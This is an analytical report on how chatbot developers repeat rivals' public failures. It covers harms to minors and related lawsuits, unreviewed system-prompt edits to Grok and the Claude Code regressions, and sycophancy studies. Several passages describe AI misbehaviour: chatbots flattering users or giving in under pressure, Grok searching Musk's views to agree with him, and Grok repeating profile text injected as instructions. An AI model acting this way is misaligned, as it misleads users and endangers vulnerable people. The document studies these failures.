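In February 2023, the behavior of Microsoft's chatbot Sydney publicly showed developers that long conversations were a problem. OpenAI was unusually well placed to learn from this because Sydney ran on an OpenAI model. But rivals were never likely to copy Microsoft's five-turn limit on conversations, because it would ruin a companion app and badly damage a general assistant.

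The features that bring people back can also deepen their dependence. A chatbot that remembers a user's past troubles and keeps the same persona feels more like a friend, and it is available at any hour. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its goal "isn't to hold people's attention". But The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* cites a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 that listed interactions with real people among ChatGPT's competition.

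### Early warnings from companion apps

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority said the app put children and emotionally fragile people at risk. The app had no age check and did not block users even when they said they were minors. In app store reviews, users had already complained of sexual content.

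Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika that month. The change distressed many adult users who had grown attached to their bots, so a sudden fix can itself hurt the people who depend on the product most. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million and found that its newer age checks were still inadequate. This was a formal finding against a developer, but it was made under data protection law and did not concern a death.

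In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a man in his thirties who had spent six weeks discussing his fears about climate change with a bot on an app called Chai. His widow believed he would still be alive without the bot, though no court has tested this. Chai's founders said they had added a message pointing people to help, but journalists at Motherboard still got dangerous replies about suicide from the app.

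Snap launched My AI, a chatbot inside Snapchat built on OpenAI's technology, a few weeks after the Italian order. In March 2023, *The Washington Post* reported that a tester posing as a 13-year-old girl had received encouraging answers about a relationship with a 31-year-old man. Snap had an age for every account because users give their date of birth when they register, but My AI did not reliably use it. About three weeks later, Snap said the bot would now take users' ages into account. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator, referred a complaint about My AI's risks to young users to the Justice Department, which is not a finding that Snap broke the law.

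By the spring of 2023, any developer could have known that minors would use these products, that some users would become attached to them, and that a person in crisis might discuss suicide with a bot. Character.AI still allowed teenagers to have open-ended conversations with its characters. According to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026), former Google employees Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas founded the company in November 2021, and users created most of its characters.

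Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October, alleging that the app had caused his death. Character.AI announced new protections on the day she sued, including changes to its models for minors and a notice after an hour of use. In December 2024 it introduced a separate model for teenagers, and in November 2025 it stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s.

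### Meta, xAI and OpenAI

Developers usually dispute what they knew, but Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's written internal standards allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, said those passages were an error, and removed them. By then Garcia's lawsuit had been public for ten months, and *The Wall Street Journal* had reported in April that Meta's bots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. About two weeks after the Reuters report, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid conversations with teenagers about romance, self-harm and eating disorders. It paused teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026, shortly before a trial in New Mexico over child safety on its platforms.

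xAI released its companion characters in July 2025, when all the earlier cases except the Reuters report were public. One was Ani, a flirtatious anime woman with an affection score that rose as the user kept talking to her and unlocked more sexual behaviour. At the time, Apple's store rated the app as suitable from age 12. In January 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media reported that Grok was still poor at identifying teenage users.

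The best-documented case against a general-purpose assistant concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. They said that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen’s Suicide*. They also claimed that OpenAI could have stopped these conversations, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT drew Adam away from his family.

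Adam's family also alleged that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to compete with Google, leaving too little time for safety testing (Los Angeles Times, 2025). In October 2025, citing OpenAI's policy documents, the family's lawyers said in a *News Alert* (2025) that the company had twice removed suicide-prevention safeguards before Adam's death to increase engagement.

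OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI said in its answer in court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it. The counts of 377 flags and more than 100 referrals could both be accurate, in which case OpenAI's software detected the danger many times but no person stepped in.

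The Raines want ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when someone discusses methods of suicide or self-harm, but OpenAI has trained it to respond with empathy and refer the person to help. Ending the chat would prevent a harmful answer later in the conversation, but it could leave someone in crisis feeling abandoned.

OpenAI had less excuse than Character.AI for being surprised, because it faced the problem later. Its August post said that it had watched people turn to ChatGPT for "deeply personal decisions", and the company had already researched emotional reliance. It therefore had reason to see the lawsuits over companion apps as relevant to ChatGPT, though it might have thought they did not apply to an assistant sold for writing and coding.

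### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued and launched them 34 days later. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent who links accounts with a teenager can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or turn off its memory. The teenager's account also gets less sexual, romantic and violent role-play. If software detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the situation and alert the parent if they see signs of acute distress. In August, OpenAI had described human review for users planning to hurt other people, but not for users planning to hurt themselves.

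ChatGPT's parental controls mostly help teenagers whose parents already know they use it. The teenager has to agree to link the accounts and can unlink them later, although ChatGPT then notifies the parent.

Age prediction is meant to identify ChatGPT users who are under 18. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published in September, said the company would put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. The rollout began four months later. A model estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day it is active and the user's stated age, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the restrictions for teenagers, which an adult can lift by sending a selfie to an identity-checking service. OpenAI's announcement gave no error rates, so it is hard to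 know how many teenagers the model still misclassifies as adults.

In May 2026 OpenAI addressed risks that build up over several chats. A user might hint at suicide in one conversation, then ask a question in the next that looks harmless by itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short notes that a specialized model writes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT uses them for a limited time, and only when there is a serious safety concern.

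OpenAI reported that the May update improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. But in October 2025 it had reported over 95% reliability in long, challenging conversations, as The Decoder noted, and a 95% rate can't rise by half. Either the new test was much harder or the old one missed many failures. Since OpenAI published the improvement without the starting rate, readers can't work out how often ChatGPT still fails.

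OpenAI then made a separate version of ChatGPT the default for anyone who says they are 13 to 17 or whom it estimates to be under 18. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the chatbot should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. These rules address the problems with Replika fairly directly, but they came three and a half years later. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) cautions that the age prediction and automated protections still have limits.

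### Courts, regulators and new laws

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims in Garcia's lawsuit. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all of them. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She also held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the alleged lack of age verification, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling allowed Garcia to seek evidence but did not decide whether her allegations were true.

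Nobody tested them at trial. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and Garcia dismissed the case permanently in October, on undisclosed terms. Three other families' suits against Character.AI ended the same way that month, according to Moen, including one from Colorado parents over their 13-year-old daughter. Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", though Harrison Dupré notes that it also struggled to earn revenue.

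OpenAI now faces far more litigation. Florida sued it in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. They also say it collected children's data without proper consent, and they treat its models' sycophancy as evidence that it manipulates users to keep them engaged. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group representing private plaintiffs, announced new suits the same week, one over the death of a 15-year-old. As of late October, no court had ruled on any of the states' claims.

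*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it had built protections "that many other AI products lack" and that policies should apply to the whole industry. If OpenAI is right, many competitors have not adopted these protections despite its public problems.

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and limit the harm their companion chatbots do to children. The FTC was gathering information, not accusing the companies of breaking the law. The subpoenas covered in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) are separate from this inquiry.

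California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is a machine and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York has a similar but narrower law.

Many more proposals are pending. Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. In Congress, senators introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). Another bill would prohibit chatbots from having romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

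Ambrose argues that age verification and outright bans did not work for social media, and prefers parental controls and industry standards. But voluntary standards would leave safety decisions to companies that were slow to act on earlier cases. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) found that technology companies were also pressing states for legal wording that would exempt some of their main products.

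### Did lawsuits move rivals faster than publicity?

The table compares when each developer came under pressure over its own chatbot with when it acted.

| Developer | Pressure over its own product | First response | Later, stricter step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snap | Newspaper report, March 2023 | April 2023: bot takes account of registered age | January 2024: parents can switch the bot off |
| Character.AI | Garcia lawsuit, October 2024 | Same day: changes for minors | November 2025: no open-ended chat for under-18s |
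| Meta | Reuters report, August 2025 | August 2025: romance and self-harm off limits with teenagers | January 2026: AI characters paused for teenagers |
| OpenAI | Raine lawsuit, August 2025 | September 2025: parental controls | January 2026: age prediction |

Companies responded to both lawsuits and newspaper reports within about five weeks, so the dates don't show that lawsuits get faster responses. Their effects are also hard to separate because the news covered the lawsuits. Character.AI must have prepared at least some of its changes before Garcia sued, and OpenAI said it had already planned to publish more about people in distress.

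Developers seem to respond more to lawsuits over their own products than to lawsuits over a competitor's. OpenAI launched parental controls about a month after the Raines sued it, but more than eleven months after Garcia sued Character.AI. Meta still had its rule about romantic conversations ten months after Garcia sued. xAI launched Ani two months after the judge let Garcia's case proceed, when it was clear that a chatbot developer might have to defend its design in court.

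Meta's pause in January 2026 may be an exception, since it came two months after Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors, but Meta was also about to go on trial itself. Character.AI made its decision after a year of litigation, the FTC inquiry and California's new law, and it is unclear which of these persuaded the company.

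## Prompt edits and other changes made around the model

Developers responded to several of the failures described so far without retraining a model. OpenAI first reduced GPT-4o's flattery by editing its system prompt, and Google may have used prompt rewriting to diversify Gemini's pictures of people. Such changes take little time or money, but they can also cause failures, because they can alter how a product behaves even when the trained model stays the same.

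### How one edit reaches every user

When someone sends a message to a chatbot, the developer's software combines it with other text, usually including the system prompt, the conversation so far, any search results, and whatever the product has stored about the user. The model processes all of it as one sequence and can't reliably distinguish the developer's instructions from text written by a stranger.

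Developers store the system prompt on their own servers, so an engineer can edit it and, within minutes, change what the model receives with every user's next message.

System prompts have also become very long. AI World found that some chatbots load up to 70 pages of instructions, or nearly 25,000 words, before the user types anything. A new line can interact with any of the existing instructions. Some lines look like patches for odd model behavior. Willison (2026) quotes one from OpenAI's coding tool Codex that tells GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins, gremlins or raccoons unless they are clearly relevant.

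A new model obviously calls for a full round of safety tests, but a one-line prompt edit looks too minor to need one. Running every test on every edit would also lose much of the speed that makes prompt edits useful. Developers therefore have a practical reason to test edits less, even though an edit can affect just as many people as a new model.

### The unauthorized edit to Grok's prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X, such as why enterprise software is hard to replace. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had modified Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process.

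xAI did not name the person or publish the line. Grok itself told users that its instructions were to accept the claims as real and mention them even when the question was unrelated, according to *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*. That is weak evidence, because a chatbot can invent an account of its own instructions. But researchers reproduced the off-topic answers by putting an instruction of this kind before their questions, as State of Digital Publishing reported, so a single added instruction could explain what happened.

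xAI had dealt with a similar edit three months earlier. In February 2025 Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had pushed the change without approval. Babuschkin said the employee had thought it would help.

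xAI therefore repeated its own mistake in May, and it can't have lacked information about that mistake. The company had a review process by then, but an employee could evidently bypass it. A stronger process would use software to block deployment of a new prompt until a second person had approved it.

### Search results and user profiles

Text can also enter the model's input from outside the company. In July 2025, users asked xAI's new Grok 4 model for its surname. It didn't have one, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", according to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025). The meme came from Grok's antisemitic posts earlier that month. Deleting the instructions that xAI blamed for those posts couldn't remove everything people had written about them.

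Google's AI Overviews had repeated the glue advice for much the same reason, so xAI had a public precedent, though a fairly obscure one.

xAI described a second problem with Grok 4's searches. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked up what xAI or Musk had said so that it could agree with the company.

xAI dealt with both problems by adding instructions to the prompt. One told Grok to rely on its own analysis, not the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and to avoid searching for them. xAI later added "even when asked" to the second instruction, which suggests that users could still get Grok to search by asking. These instructions cover only questions about Grok, so a misleading page on any other subject can still affect its answers.

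The text can also come from a user's profile. In August 2026, X users got Grok to repeat inflammatory text from their profiles, including a false accusation against Musk and a call for violence, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). Grok's replies described this as a prompt injection, meaning it had wrongly treated outside text as instructions. That explanation came from Grok, not xAI, so it is no more reliable than Grok's account of its prompt in May 2025.

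If Grok was only repeating text because users asked it to, the closer precedent is Tay, which did the same. This is harder to block when the offensive words are in a profile, because a filter that checks only the user's message may find nothing harmful. A filter on the finished reply would check those words, but one designed for hate speech might still miss a false accusation.

### Memory and default settings in Claude Code

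In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, complained for weeks that it had got worse, and they were right. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, noted that the problems came from three separate changes Anthropic had made to the software around the models, not from the models themselves.

| Change | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
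| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Claude seemed less intelligent |
| Older reasoning deleted when a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April | Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | Coding quality fell |

The second change was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, so that an idle session would resume faster. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again on every later turn. The model kept working without a record of why it had taken its earlier actions, although the model itself had not changed.

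Anthropic had tested the other two changes. According to The Decoder, internal tests had shown that medium effort gave only slightly worse results on most tasks, with much shorter waits. InfoQ (2026) reported that the instruction to keep answers short had passed weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop in quality only when it ran a broader set of tests during its investigation.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose a model solves 80% of coding tasks and an edit lowers this to 77%. A developer would need to run about 2,900 tasks with each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, or somewhat fewer if it used the same tasks for both. A test with a few hundred tasks would usually miss the drop.

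User complaints didn't quickly reveal the cause either. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

### Routing and models that change under the same name

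Many products can use more than one model, and routing software decides which one answers. OpenAI's router, for example, moves some sensitive conversations to a model that reasons for longer. A change to the router could therefore send distressed users to a different model even if the models themselves stayed the same. Kirgis and colleagues point out that outsiders can't test the router at scale because it isn't available through the API.

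A developer can also replace the model behind a name. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to the newer gemini-3.8-flash. According to Facchini's *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), Google announced the change in its changelog, but the model's responses did not indicate it.

Facchini had been testing how models choose startups to invest in, using the same pitch but varying the founder's name and university. Both Gemini models offered more money to founders from elite universities. The gap was 0.41 standard deviations for the old model in September and 0.61 for the new one in October. Facchini ran each model only once on this pitch, so the exact difference between the two gaps is uncertain. A company that had tested the old model for bias and kept requesting it by name would have been using the new model while relying on test results for the old one.

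A model's behaviour can also change without an announcement. Facchini sent identical requests to a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later. The advantage for elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and was 0.38 when the test was repeated five weeks later. None of the nine effects changed enough to pass the study's strictest test, but together they changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). Facchini couldn't tell whether OpenAI had altered the model or only how it ran. OpenAI says in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect the same model's output.

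Kirgis and colleagues found a much larger shift in GPT-5. They compared their results from early October 2025 with those of a similar test from mid-August that used the same 14 opening messages and model name. In August, harmful behaviour by GPT-5, such as reinforcing delusions, was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. By October the proportions had roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results barely changed between the two tests, so a difference in testing method is a less likely explanation.

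They used the name "gpt-5-chat-latest", which doesn't suggest a fixed version, and the change was an improvement. But a competitor that wanted to copy it couldn't have learned from the name that anything had changed, let alone what OpenAI had done.

Customers have few guarantees against such changes. Facchini read the documentation and contracts of five developers and one hosting company, and found no contract that promised a stable model. The companies' stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral, each company gave three months' notice instead of the six it had promised. Anthropic makes the firmest promise that a fixed version will stay the same, but that promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings, which make up much of the deployment layer.

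### Review, testing and published prompts

Software companies have long had ways to stop a small change from breaking a product, and AI developers can use them without having read a competitor's postmortem. A second person reviews the change, automated regression tests check that whatever worked before still works, and a staged rollout gives the new version to a small share of users first.

After the May 2025 incident, xAI promised stricter review, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and public system prompts. It didn't promise regression tests or a staged rollout. Less than eight weeks later, the faulty July update still went live. Monitoring can shorten a failure only if someone has the authority to switch the bot off quickly.

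Anthropic's regression tests for Claude Code missed a modest loss of quality. A staged rollout didn't stop OpenAI from releasing a flattering version of GPT-4o, because trial users liked it. Staged rollouts are also too slow for emergencies, when a developer needs to change the prompt for everyone at once. A developer can reduce this problem by letting engineers restore an earlier, tested prompt immediately while new wording goes through the slower process.

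Publishing prompts lets outsiders check them too. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude apps, with a record of changes, since August 2024, according to *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The published text leaves out the descriptions of the model's tools. In November 2025 the institute also credited xAI with publishing its prompts, but found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or DeepSeek. By April 2026 Willison was calling Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts for its chat products. He may not have counted xAI's collection, or xAI may have stopped updating it.

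xAI's collection had already failed once. One of the lines that the company blamed for Grok's July 2025 posts had never appeared in it, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, discovered. xAI was updating the collection by hand, so the public was reviewing a different prompt from the one Grok was using. Willison recommended that xAI's software publish each prompt automatically when it goes live.

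Regulators may see more than the public does. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to include the system prompt in a report on each model, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the code, xAI has signed its safety chapter, and Meta has declined. But a prompt in a report can be out of date within days. For example, Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short was live for only four days.

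## Shared technical causes or a failure to learn

Ordinary review could have stopped the unauthorized edit to Grok's prompt. Flattery and false answers are harder to blame on one company, because the large developers train similar models on similar data. A rival that repeats such a failure may have ignored the lesson, or it may have known about the problem but had no good way to prevent it.

AI developers may repeat a competitor's public failure because they have similar data, training and incentives, and knowing about the failure does not tell them how to fix it. Another possible explanation is that a usable fix existed but the company did not adopt it, because nobody there knew of it or because the company decided against it.

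Both explanations can apply to the same failure. Web captions push every image generator towards drawing doctors as men, so the bias starts with a shared cause. If one developer then finds an easy fix and another ignores it, the second developer's failure to learn explains why its product is still biased.

### Four questions that separate the explanations

1. Was the cause public before the rival's release?
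2. Did an affordable remedy exist?
3. Did the rival test for the failure?
4. Did the failure become rarer at rivals after disclosure?

A rival had little to learn from if the cause of the earlier failure was still secret. When the cause was public, whether the rival failed to learn depends mostly on how much work the remedy would have taken, which outsiders rarely know. The best evidence that a remedy was practical is that a similar product already had it, or that the rival introduced it soon after its own failure. Snap took about three weeks to make My AI use the ages it already had on file, so that remedy can't have taken very much work.

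A developer that tests its own model for a failure a competitor has made public has taken the warning at least somewhat seriously. If it finds the failure and releases the model anyway, it either had no fix or chose not to wait for one.

The trend after disclosure helps show whether anyone had a remedy. If a failure becomes rare at some developers but stays common at others, the laggards could probably have done better. A shared cause is more likely if the failure stays common everywhere, including at the company that first explained it. Sycophancy seemed to fit this second pattern in 2025. Anthropic's researchers had described it in 2022, but the company's Claude Sonnet 3.7 still approved of users far more often than people did. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from tests of each other's models. Anthropic reported some sycophancy in every model tested except OpenAI's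 o3, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

### Grok 4.1: a rival that tested and released anyway

xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, almost seven months after OpenAI withdrew its flattering update. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives results from a sycophancy test that Anthropic researchers had published in 2023. In this test a user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer, for example that the missing element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen. The older Grok 4 was sycophantic 7% of the time. Grok 4.1 was sycophantic 19% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 23% when it didn't. The card says that training against sycophancy reduced it, but does not explain why the rate had roughly tripled.

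Less than five months later, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a rate of 3–4% on the same test. During training, xAI had another model judge how severe an undesirable behaviour was and lowered the reward accordingly. When xAI released Grok 4.1 with the failure, it had therefore already measured it, had a competitor's test for it, and could probably have fixed it. On this evidence, Grok 4.1 is a case of failure to learn.

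But on xAI's own test, Grok 4.20 scored about the same as Grok 4. xAI took questions from real conversations and made two versions of each by adding opposing opinions. A question about UFO sightings, for example, came with the opinion that aliens are real or that they aren't. Grok 4's answers differed substantially between the two versions 36% of the time, compared with 35% and 38% for the two configurations of Grok 4.20. So xAI had a remedy for the model giving in to wrong facts, but perhaps not for it adjusting its answers to people's opinions.

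Outsiders can tell whether a company tested for a failure only if the company publishes the results. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the industry's usual safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which covers a later model in the line, has sections on child safety, self-harm and sycophancy.

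### Do rivals' models make the same mistakes?

If similar data and training cause failures, models from different companies should often be wrong in the same way. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers from two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, which had 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

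On the first leaderboard, having the same developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5 points. More accurate models therefore tend to share more of their remaining mistakes, even when competitors built them.

Leading models also share weaknesses in science. For *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,125 questions based on real research tasks in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded and struggled on mostly the same tasks, with correlations above 0.8 between every pair in chemistry and physics. All four models made the same mistake on 4 of 22 questions about making a class of porous materials.

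The pattern extends to forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training barely changed the correlations.

None of this identifies the cause. Song and colleagues suggest that similar training data and objectives are a plausible source, but they did not test this. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study in which small models estimated quantities, lists features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key as two other possibilities. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possible mistakes, too few to account for most of the shared error.

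Question difficulty is harder to rule out as the reason two models make the same mistakes. Suppose two unrelated models each answer 60% of questions correctly. If every question is equally hard, they will both be right or both be wrong on 52% of them (0.6² + 0.4²). Now suppose each model gets 90% right on the easy half of the questions and 30% right on the hard half. Their overall accuracy is still 60%, but they now match on 70% of questions. Anyone who ignored difficulty would wrongly attribute the extra 18 percentage points to a shared flaw.

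Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards, allowing for how hard each question was. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that all the models got wrong because of a shared flaw would simply look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share a good deal, they found almost no excess agreement. It appeared once they added other companies' models for comparison. They concluded that their data could not show whether the models share flaws or some questions are just harder.

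Even a habit that models clearly share may be easy to change. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues argued that language models write so alike that they form an "Artificial Hivemind", and that developers would have to fix this in training. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models from three companies for metaphors about time, and about 80% of the answers compared it to a river. Yet changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. A common cause therefore doesn't rule out an easy fix, and how hard a failure is to fix needs separate evidence.

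### How models hold a position under pressure

Most of these studies used exam-style questions, which don't closely resemble the failures that embarrassed developers. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, came closer to those failures by testing how 60 models from 13 developers responded to a user who wouldn't accept their answer. In one four-turn scene, the user insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and becomes contemptuous. In others, the user begs for a false doctor's note or wants encouragement to quit work and trade shares. AI models labelled whether the tested model kept its position in each conversation, and their labels closely matched Parikh's own on a sample of 198 conversations.

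Whether a model held its position depended mainly on its generation. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) summarizes an earlier panel of 38 models, in which the oldest third gave way 43% of the time and models released since mid-2025 gave way 23% of the time. In the larger panel, how often a model gave way correlated at −0.67 with its release date and −0.64 with a public index of capability. On the first three scenes, differences between developers were too small to distinguish from chance.

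How a model held its position depended much more on who built it. Anthropic's models named the user's feelings in 77% of these conversations, compared with an average of 41% across the panel. Google's models cited their own rules or their nature as an AI in 37%, about three times the average. OpenAI's models warned users less than half as often as average.

These differences in manner are good evidence that a developer's own choices shape its models, whatever data it shares with rivals. The improvement across generations may have come from developers learning from one another's failures, or more capable models may be harder to talk out of a correct answer. Parikh could not separate these explanations because newer models are nearly always more capable.

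Greater capability alone doesn't seem to prevent sycophancy. The link between capability and resistance to sycophancy was weaker among Google's models than among OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and Meta's four models didn't show it. *The Granularity Gap* also found that Gemini 3.0 was about as sycophantic as the less capable Gemini 2.0.

Developers did differ widely in six further scenes. Anthropic's models gave way 7% of the time, xAI's 12%, OpenAI's 38%, Google's 44% and Meta's 58%. Much of the gap came from one scene, in which a student leaves nursing school one term early to run an online shop. All nine OpenAI models released in 2026 warned the student and then took the warning back. Parikh counted this as giving way but accepts that many readers would find it reasonable.

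Some developers may also have a remedy that their rivals can't copy because it isn't public. Parikh ran the cat-naming test on models from four open training pipelines, whose developers publish versions of the model from different stages of training. None of these models resisted a user who added "right?", though the newest commercial models often do. This suggests that commercial developers use a training step that the published recipes lack. If so, a small developer that follows those recipes lacks the remedy because the step is unpublished, not because the developer failed to learn from its competitors.

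### The five families of failure compared

The table applies the four questions to a repeat from each family. False answers have two rows because checking one advertisement is very different from checking billions of searches. A practical remedy here means one that would have left the product able to do its main job.

| Failure and later case | Cause public? | Affordable remedy? | Did the rival test for it? | Rarer at rivals since? | Better explanation |
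|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive output: Grok, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | New models, yes; this update, unclear | Unclear | Failed learning |
| Biased images: Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | Not for a model people download | Unknown | Not reliably | Common cause |
| False answer in an advertisement: Bard | Yes | Yes | Apparently not | Unknown | Failed learning |
| False search answers: AI Overviews | Yes | In part | Yes | Somewhat | Mostly common cause |
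| Flattery: Grok 4.1 | Yes | In part | Yes | Depends on the test | Both |
| Harm to minors: Meta and OpenAI, 2025 | Yes | In part | Unknown | Unknown | Both |

A failure to learn fits best as an explanation where ordinary care would have prevented the problem. Google could have looked up Bard's claim about the telescope, and xAI could have checked Grok's finished replies, as Meta did three years earlier with BlenderBot 3. A shared technical cause fits better where a company would have had to change what its model had learned, as Stability AI would have had to do.

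Differences between companies are also evidence against a common cause for offensive output. ADL (2026), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, tested six companies' models in more than 25,000 chats. In one case, researchers asked for a summary of an article denying the Holocaust and talking points to support it. Claude scored 80 out of 100, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21, according to JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*. If shared training data determined the outcome, the scores would be much closer. ADL's index measures how models handle hateful requests, not how often they produce abuse unprompted, as Grok did. It also covers anti-Zionist claims, and people disagree about which of those are antisemitic.

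Harm to minors resulted partly from a failure to learn and partly from a shared technical problem. Meta could have forbidden romantic chats with children by changing a written rule, and it did so after Reuters exposed the rule. OpenAI's safeguards weakened in long conversations, and no competitor had published a reliable fix for that.

The table is weakest on whether a failure became rarer, because hardly anyone has run the same test on several companies' products before and after a disclosure. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC came closest, and found fewer news answers with significant problems in the second round. But the assistants may have improved because their underlying models did, not because developers learned from a competitor's public failure.

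### Does a common cause excuse anyone?

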